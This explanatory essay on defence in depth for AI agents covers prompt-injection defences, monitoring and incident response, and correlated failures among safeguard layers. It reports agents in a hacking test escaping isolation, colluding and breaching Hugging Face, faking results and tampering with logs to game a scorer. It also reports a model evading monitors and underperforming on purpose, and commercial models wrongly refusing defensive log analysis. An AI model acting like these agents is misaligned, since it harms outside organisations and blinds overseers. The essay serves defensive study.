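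Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never when the agents also passed instructions and data to each other separately. On another benchmark, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

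The need for CaMeL may also shrink, since GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, resisted all 949 attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to a particular model might succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed ones.

So far CaMeL seems to have had more influence on research than on products. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Speed is one obstacle to wider use, since *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Another is that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

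In May 2026, Microsoft released a related design, FIDES, as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the content keeps these labels as it passes through each tool.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

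Control engineers have long faced the problem of using a component that performs well but is too complicated to verify. One solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally operates the machine, and a simpler one serves as a backup. The backup performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the backup if the machine nears a state from which the backup could not recover it.

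The complex controller can therefore contain errors, as long as the other two components work and the switch happens in time. The engineers need to verify only the simple parts.

The refund assistant's payment code has a similar role. It doesn't need to understand the customer's email to keep refunds within safe limits. The shop's problem is easier than an aircraft's in one respect. An aircraft has to keep flying after the complex controller fails, so its backup has to be able to fly the aircraft. The shop's backup can usually make no payment and queue the email for staff.

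But Simplex depends on measuring how close the system is to danger. Engineers can measure this by an aircraft's speed and angle, and the shop can measure it by the pounds refunded. There is no comparable measurement for whether a letter is misleading or medical advice is harmful. Doing nothing isn't always safe either. The customer whose lamp burned her son's hand needs a quick answer, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

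### How Gemini checks an electricity bill

Commercial agents usually combine deterministic rules with models. In November 2026, Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* illustrated Gemini's safeguards with the example of a user who receives a $389 electricity bill and asks Gemini to check the electricity company's website and past bills in their email. Gemini finds that the heat pump has been switching on at about 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive.

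| Step | Safeguard | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini opens the website and downloads old bills | Agent Compute Engine runs the work in an isolated virtual machine | Deterministic |
| The emails, bills and web pages arrive | Classifiers scan them for hidden instructions before the planning model reads them | Model-based |
| Gemini reads them | Checks in the model look for injections and help it to treat the content as information | Model-based |
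| Gemini opens a link or sends data out | Rules outside the model restrict which addresses it can use | Deterministic |
| Gemini runs a script to compare the bills | Policy Guardian passes routine commands by fixed rules | Deterministic |
| A command is ambiguous or risky | A language model compares it with the request and the history of the session | Model-based |
| Gemini is about to change something on a website or in a connected tool | Action Safety Agent compares the action with the request and earlier steps, and asks the user to confirm high-impact actions | Not specified |
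| Gemini reaches a sign-in page | The user takes over the browser | Human, but what triggers the handover is not specified |

Gemini meets all three of Willison's conditions in this task because it reads emails that anyone could have sent, has access to the user's files, and can open web pages. Google's main deterministic protection against data theft is therefore its rules on outgoing links. Google's reason for these rules is that no detector catches every injection, which is the reason Willison would give too.

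The Action Safety Agent is important because it can ask for confirmation even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for a website. If it is a language model, as its name and task suggest, a hidden instruction might cause it to treat switching to a different electricity plan as part of the original request, and it would not ask the user to confirm. A fixed rule that every change of contract needs confirmation would not have this weakness, but somebody would have to define what counts as a change of contract on every website.

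Google says it tests the layers together, using injections planted in documents, emails and web pages. Its account gives no failure rates for any layer or for the whole system, so outsiders can check that the design makes sense, but not how much protection it gives.

### What the refund assistant would lose

An obvious objection to all these limits is that an agent is useful because it can do things, and each limit stops it from doing some of them. For the refund assistant, the losses are fairly small:

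| Limit | What the assistant loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own permissions | Refunds for people who didn't place the order, such as someone who received the lamp as a gift | Refunds for buyers |
| Sandbox | Installing new software to open an unusual attachment | Reading photos and PDFs |
| Blocked network connections | Checking a courier's tracking page, until the shop adds it to the list | Access to orders, payments and email |
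| No access to keys | Nothing a customer would notice | All its functions |
| £500 daily limit | An immediate refund for the 14th customer with a cracked £38 lamp | A normal day with ten such refunds |
| Approval above £50 | Immediate refunds on expensive goods | Immediate refunds on the lamp |
| A plan fixed before it reads the email | Responses to problems that nobody planned for | Routine refunds |

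The fixed plan reduces the system's usefulness the most. A customer whose lamp sparked would get her £38 back, but no warning to unplug it. The shop could reduce this loss by adding "anything else" to the problems that the quarantined model can report, and sending those emails to a person. The shop would then depend on that model to distinguish a burn from a crack.

The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents. A shop knows which three systems its assistant needs to contact, but Google can't list in advance every website that Gemini's users will need. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider this a good trade for security, but someone who bought an agent for its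 flexibility may not. Meta also expects its rule to fit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

Even then, some limits are worth having because they have few drawbacks. Keeping keys away from the model takes some engineering work but hardly affects what the agent can do for its user. A firm boundary can also let an agent work more freely inside it. NVIDIA's scheme, for example, allows a coding agent to read and change almost any file in its workspace without asking. With a good sandbox, a programmer can leave the agent running over lunch instead of having to approve each command or accept the risk of not checking them.

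## Monitoring, incident response and recovery

Preventive layers need detection behind them, because a safeguard that fails to stop something usually fails to report it too. A programmer who leaves an agent running over lunch relies on its sandbox for safety, and if the sandbox has a fault, the screen may still look normal when they return. Similarly, a filter that misses an attack logs the email as ordinary, and payment code with too loose a limit logs an excessive refund as ordinary. Without detection, such failures continue until somebody happens to notice.

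### Patterns across many requests

Suppose a fraudster opens ten accounts with the shop, buys a £38 lamp through each, and sends ten emails on the same day claiming that the lamps arrived cracked. The emails contain no hidden instructions, so the input filter passes them. Each refund follows from the customer's message, so the judge approves it. Each refund also meets the payment code's rules, and the total of £380 is within the daily limit.

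The fraud shows up only when someone counts the claims. If the shop normally gets two claims a day for damaged lamps, and claims arrive independently, it should see ten or more in a day about once in 59 years. An alarm on that count could mean fraud or a badly packed delivery, and the shop would want to know about either.

Unlike a filter, monitoring compares messages and actions across requests, accounts and the steps of a task. It can catch an agent that leaks somebody's data by looking up an address, opening a file and sending an email, even if each step is allowed on its own.

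### From the log to the repair

Noticing a pattern protects nobody unless something follows from it. Seven things have to happen, and each can go wrong:

- Record: the system logs every message, action and result. This fails if nobody turned on logging for one of the tools, or if the agent can edit the log.
- Detect: a rule or a model picks out the suspicious activity. This fails if the rule covers only the frauds the shop has seen before.
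- Alert: the warning reaches a person or an automatic control. This fails if it goes to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.
- Decide: someone judges how serious it is and what to do. This fails if the person on duty doesn't understand the warning or lacks the authority to act on it.
- Stop: the shop cuts off the agent's access. This fails if a second copy of the agent is still running, or if a stolen password still works.
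- Restore: staff return the system to a state they know to be good, reversing payments and replacing passwords and keys. This fails if they restore a backup that the attacker had already altered.
- Learn: the shop finds the cause and changes something. This fails if it fixes one flaw and leaves the behaviour that found it.

The first five steps must all work before the agent stops, unlike layers, where one that works can be enough to prevent a harm. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Spending money on a better detector doesn't help if nobody reads its alerts.

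### Why minutes matter

Time to detection is the time from the first harmful action to the first alert about it. Time to containment is the time from that alert until the agent can do no more harm. If an agent takes *r* harmful actions per second, the number it completes is

$$N = r\,(T_d + T_c)$$

where *T_d* is the time to detection and *T_c* the time to containment, both in seconds. Suppose the shop has carelessly given its assistant access to the whole customer list, and an attacker gets it to copy out one record per second.

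| How the shop responds | Time to detection | Time to containment | Records copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find the problem the next morning | 15 hours | 1 hour | 57,600 |
| An alert wakes someone who has to investigate first | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| An automatic control cuts off access | 1 minute | 10 seconds | 70 |

A dishonest clerk copying one record by hand every two minutes would have taken 480 records in the first case. Response times that are tolerable when a person is responsible can be far too slow when an agent is.

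Automatic controls are fast, but they also act on false alarms. The shop can limit the harm by letting the control pause refunds and leaving it to a person to restart them. A false alarm might then delay a customer's refund by a few hours, which does very little harm. For an agent that can't safely stop midway, such as one moving a database, the deployer would need to plan stopping points beforehand.

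### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular vulnerability.

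OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also ran without the system prompts that OpenAI's products use and without "auto-review", a judge that checks risky actions. OpenAI monitored some models' reasoning, but had concentrated that monitoring on internal coding work. The main safeguards left were the agents' isolation from the internet and from one another, and the company's ordinary security monitoring.

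The test itself made matters worse. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and at least some of these are impossible. Agents stuck on them began looking for other ways to get a passing score. They found weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face:

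| Date | What staff found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The technical report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
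| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |

Recording, detection and alerting all worked on 27 June, and the responders identified the right test. The failure was in the decision that followed, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI acted on 5 July, but it treated the problem mainly as a vulnerability in the package service. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, through flaws that the repair had not covered.

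Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What the agents reached, and who noticed

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. The attack began early the next morning, a Saturday, and lasted until 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

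METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the scale most clearly. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved used the research model.

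A monitor that looked at these agents one at a time could have missed much of the important behaviour, because one agent coordinated hundreds of others and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR examined the agents' reasoning and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most joined anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the review on the forum LessWrong, includes one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

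OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the passing answers, so they could have submitted them and left Hugging Face alone.

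Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used language models to sort through its security logs and that the correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

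OpenAI's response can't be credited with ending the incident. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process had shut them down. Nobody has explained what that process was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. It includes only the actions the company could recover. The attack reached several clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

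### Stopping the agents and cleaning up

Agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Most of the damage that OpenAI dates to that day happened in those five and a half hours, when agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

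An agent acting once per second could take about 20,000 actions in that time. Faster detection would have helped, but a faster decision after the alert could have prevented much of the loss even without it.

Cleaning up was harder than stopping the tests. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage. By 23 July it had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down, but it found another version in use six days later. A company can't be sure it has stopped a model without a complete list of where copies are running.

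On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Removing an intruder's account achieves little if that intruder, or the next one, can create another. A restoration has to replace every secret the attacker could have copied. Good records make this easier, because staff have to assume an agent read every secret if the log doesn't show which ones it read.

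Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because the logs were full of attack commands and their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This is the phishing problem again, and here the wrong refusal slowed down the defence. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need one.

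OpenAI's most visible response came later. It says it paused some aspects of AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026). Even a partial pause shows that recovery can require stopping work far beyond the agents that caused the harm.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that its products have safeguards that would have detected the behaviour. It gives three pieces of evidence:

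- Its filters flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe.
- With the system prompt and software from Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to as little as 1% of the original level, or less.
- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

METR also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, although assessing the filters was outside its remit. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI produced all three results itself, after it knew what to look for, and describes the second and third as preliminary. Flagging an action also doesn't prevent it unless the flag leads to a block, as the alert of 27 June showed.

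A replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted if auto-review had been blocking their actions. They might have given up, or they might have tried to fool auto-review, just as they spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist.

The incident therefore tested only isolation backed by ordinary security monitoring, and that combination failed badly. OpenAI had chosen to remove or weaken several layers, which is understandable because a test of what a model can do is of little use if the model refuses to do it. But INSAG's warning against running a reactor with one level missing applies here. With the filters off, safety depended more on the isolation, and OpenAI had not strengthened it enough to compensate.

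### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A developer can have a second model read this reasoning along with the actions and flag anything worrying. An action log for the refund assistant might show only that it looked up ten orders. Its reasoning might also show that a forwarded receipt contained an instruction to issue ten refunds, and staff could step in before the assistant issued any.

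In their reasoning, the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about cheating, and at least 20% of those in METR's dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Some succeeded on a small scale. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, apparently to test the technique. METR found no sign that the agents had tried to disguise their reasoning, so it was in some respects better evidence than the log of their actions.

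OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two organisations may mean different things, since a log can accurately record a false result. Either way, it is risky for a monitor to treat every recorded result as true.

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert, on 19 July, came eight days after the breach. The comparison favours the new monitor, because OpenAI improved its methods using what it learned from this incident.

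People or models also have to read all this text. METR's reviewers had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Sol made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

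A more basic problem is that the reasoning may stop being informative. On 3 September 2026, eight days after publishing its technical report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI scored Astra's control at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

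The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces OpenAI's account of the tests. The testers did nothing to change what the model revealed in some tests, and gave it a reason to evade the monitor in others. Given such a reason, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

OpenAI points out that these results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no evidence of messages concealed in innocent-looking reasoning, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra reveals less in its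 reasoning.

One suspected cause is Astra's design. Forkast attributes the change to "recurrent depth", in which a model repeats part of its internal calculation before producing more text, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

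Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recalls a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that had already called reasoning monitoring valuable but "fragile". A deployer should use it while it works, but not as a replacement for monitoring actions, accounts and network traffic. Hugging Face caught the agents from its own security logs, without access to their reasoning.

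### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's corrective plan covers nearly every layer:

| Layer | Changes that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Network limits | A short list of approved destinations; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work; boundaries that the agents' environment can't alter; separate controls to detect attempts to get around them |
| Isolation | Virtual machines for untrusted code; two independent sets of network controls; tighter restrictions on shared services, or replacements for them |
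| Security testing | Regular automated attacks on its own research systems, using its own models; a wider search for vulnerabilities |
| System monitoring | The same basic monitoring everywhere; more sensors on individual machines; decoys that raise an alarm when touched; tools to halt a whole class of tests quickly |
| Reasoning monitoring | Extension to training and testing, with the aim of covering every model connected to tools; alerts around the clock |
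| Training | More examples of safe behaviour and more careful filtering of artificial data; rewards that discourage cheating and encourage honesty; training for work with other agents; thresholds for stepping in during training |
| Behaviour testing | Tests throughout a model's life, including models that stay inside the company; wider coverage of known failures; audits that look for new ones |
| Incident response | Severity levels that trigger escalation; a protocol for misbehaving models; named teams; clear authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart |

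Many of these changes were still under development in August. The plan also depends heavily on reasoning monitoring, which OpenAI soon afterwards reported was becoming less effective. The plan's network and isolation measures don't have that weakness, and they address the failure that let the agents out.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked whether the plan will work. METR's agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and planned fixes. It also allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information, though METR said it had noted any important omissions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what a fuller inquiry would cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the remedies address the causes. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

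The most important change may be a small one in the response rules. Responders who receive a serious alert from the reasoning monitor now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to people, since responders are now expected to stop the activity when in doubt. The activity on 27 June was real, so a rule like this would have paused the test.

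OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so even under this rule an hour could pass before anyone stops an agent. At one action per second, a single agent could take 3,600 actions in that hour, and 700 agents could take about 2.5 million. OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

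## How much protection several layers give together

OpenAI's plan changes safeguards in eight places, but how well safeguards protect depends less on their number than on whether they fail for sufficiently different reasons (premise 4). Ten layers that fail for similar reasons may be hardly better than one, while a few mediocre layers that fail for different reasons can be very safe together.

### When miss rates multiply

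Suppose 1,000 fraudulent emails reach the shop, and each of its two filters misses 100 of them. The shop's risk depends on how many of the 100 emails that get past one filter also get past the other. If $p_1$ is the first filter's miss rate, and $p_{2|1}$ is the second filter's miss rate on the emails that the first one missed, the joint miss rate is

$$p_{\text{joint}} = p_1 \times p_{2|1}$$

This equation is always true. The usual rule multiplies the two filters' ordinary miss rates, so it uses $p_2$ in place of $p_{2|1}$. That is correct only if the filters are independent, meaning that getting past one filter doesn't change an email's chance of getting past the other.

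| How the misses overlap | Emails that both filters miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The filters miss entirely different emails | 0 | 0% |
| The filters are independent | 10 | 1% |
| Each filter misses half of what the other misses | 50 | 5% |
| The filters miss the same emails | 100 | 10% |

If the shop tests its filters separately, it gets the same result in all four cases, because each filter misses 10%. It has to run both filters on the same emails to find out which case applies.

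Each additional independent layer multiplies the risk that every layer fails by its own failure rate, so the predicted risk soon becomes tiny. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they fail in exactly the same conditions.

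For cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same inputs:

$$p_{\text{joint}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. For two filters that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × $\rho$, so a modest correlation of 0.3 raises it from 1% to 3.7%, which is still much better than the 10% for one filter alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated layer helps as long as it blocks something that the other layer lets through.

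Designers of AI safeguards still start from the simple rule of multiplying the layers' miss rates. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, uses this rule to estimate how many attacks will get through, but concedes that an attack that gets past one of the layers that interpret meaning may well get past the others.

### One cause, several failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several layers fail together. If the shop runs its filter and its judge on the same server, and its software lets emails through when neither responds, a single crash removes both layers. A thief with a stolen administrator password could switch off the filter, raise the refund cap and delete the log. Two filters trained only on attacks in English may both miss one in Portuguese. The organisation can also be the common cause, for instance when it cuts the testing budget for every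 layer at once.

Reliability engineers usually express the size of this problem as a beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines as the probability that a common cause takes out the other layers too. If two layers have the same miss rate $p$, a share $\beta$ of each layer's misses has a common cause, and the rest are independent, then

$$p_{\text{joint}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

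With $p$ and $\beta$ both at 10%, the joint miss rate is 1.81%. If the shop then cuts each layer's miss rate to 1% but $\beta$ stays at 10%, the joint miss rate falls to 0.108%. That is a 17-fold reduction, compared with 100-fold if the layers were independent. More than nine tenths of the remaining joint misses come from the common cause. The better the individual layers are, the more the shop gains by separating them instead of improving them further.

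### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having several people write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

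Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, and had to pass 200 random test cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

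Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Studying at different universities didn't help much either, since every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

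The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that some of the critics had misdescribed their work. They had actually concluded, fairly cautiously, that separate versions may still be worth having, but that a calculation that assumes independence can make them look more reliable than they are.

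Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics in 1985. Suppose one fraud in five is hard to spot, and two separately built filters each miss 40% of the hard frauds and 2.5% of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if the filters are independent within each group, their joint miss rate is

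$$0.2 \times 0.4^2 + 0.8 \times 0.025^2 = 3.25\%$$

This is more than three times the 1% that the multiplication rule predicts, and nearly all of it comes from the hard frauds.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to programs built by different methods. They showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely, because a case that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If one fraud in five is still hard for each filter, but no fraud is hard for both, the joint miss rate falls to 0.44%, which is lower than it would be if the filters failed independently.

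Difficulty also matters for AI safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open-weight model, attacked each one separately, and recorded which harmful requests got through. Apart from one classifier that blocked almost everything, the safeguards tended to let through the same requests. Controlling for how easily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of this overlap.

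These findings weaken one of INSAG's arguments for layers, that several moderately reliable levels are easier to verify than a single near-perfect one. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 cases, the shop can confirm both figures with a few thousand tests. But they fail together only once in a million cases if their failures are independent, and checking that joint rate directly would take about three million tests without a joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must hardly ever fail.

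### A rule layer and four judges

Yang measured the overlap for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions. The study used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions the safeguards should block, such as commands that leak passwords or destroy data. Only these 560 count towards the miss rates.

The rule layer was ordinary code that searched the text of each proposed action for 174 patterns. The four judges were language models, three Claude models from Anthropic and one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every layer checked the proposed action without seeing the conversation that led to it.

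Two of the judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have got past both. In fact, 29 (5.2%) did, so each judge missed 49% of the actions that the other had missed.

The rule layer was slightly worse than these judges when tested alone, missing 75 harmful actions (13.4%). But it missed only seven (12%) of the 59 that got past Opus. Together, Opus and the rule layer missed 1.3% of all the harmful actions, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. Replacing Haiku with the less accurate rule layer therefore cut joint misses from 29 to seven.

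To compare such combinations, Yang calculated the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the combination's average miss rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus both missed 10.54%, so $g$ is also 10.54%, and

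$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.1054} = \frac{-2.961}{-2.250} \approx 1.32$$

The second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and Opus, $g$ is 11.9% and $n$ is 2.06. An $n$ slightly above two means the layers missed slightly fewer actions together than independent layers would, but with only seven joint misses, the difference could easily be chance.

The judges and the rule layer could also escalate an action to a person. The table gives the results with escalation counted first as a catch, then as a miss.

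| Combination | Joint misses (catch) | Equivalent layers (catch) | Joint misses (miss) | Equivalent layers (miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| All three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |

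The GPT-5.5 judge escalated 47 of the harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Its own miss rate is 1.4% if escalation counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. This choice changed five of the study's conclusions, and each time the judge that escalated most looked better when escalation counted as a catch. The right way to count depends on how a company handles escalated actions. If a clerk reads each one carefully, most may be catches, but if nobody is on duty and the actions go ahead anyway, they are misses. Yang had no data on human reviewers.

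Using judges from different companies did little to reduce their overlap in Yang's test, which added a judge from DeepSeek and used the two sets of test cases that did not come from the rule software's own benchmark. Paired with each of the other judges, the DeepSeek judge gave between 1.26 and 1.43 equivalent layers, roughly the same as two judges from one company. The cause of the overlap isn't clear. Shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it and counted escalations. Disguised commands don't seem to be the cause, because two judges missed them together less often than plainly written ones.

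### Choosing a layer by what it adds

The usual practice of testing several safeguards and choosing the most accurate can go wrong, as Yang's results show. Yang took every group of three judges and counted the harmful actions that an extra layer caught after all three had missed them. If escalation counts as a miss, the rule layer added 86 catches across the four groups, while a fourth judge added 22. If escalation counts as a catch, the gap narrows to 31 against 21.

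Yang then added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule layer. With escalation counted as a miss, this reduced the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions when used alone, yet added nine catches across the four groups.

Independent layers can still be weak, however. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions count as two equivalent layers, but together they still let a quarter through. The rule layer was weak on unfamiliar material. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the study's three sets of test cases, but 53% in the third, which involved cloud services and other areas that its default rules weren't written to cover.

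The low figures may also make the rule layer look better than it is. Yang helped to develop the software it belongs to. The rules had been tuned on one of the test sets, and the developers had added missing rules after testing them on another. In a separate test on 558 risky commands collected by another team, the rule layer missed 431. Those misses were only about halfway from complete overlap with the judges' misses to independence from them.

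Yang also did not establish that rules and judges are independent. The criterion was that a miss by the judge should change the odds of a rule miss by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met it, largely because there were too few joint misses to estimate the effect precisely. For GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from about a third to ten times the normal odds. The harmful actions were not adapted to the safeguards either, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that attackers who do adapt have repeatedly broken defences that did well on fixed tests.

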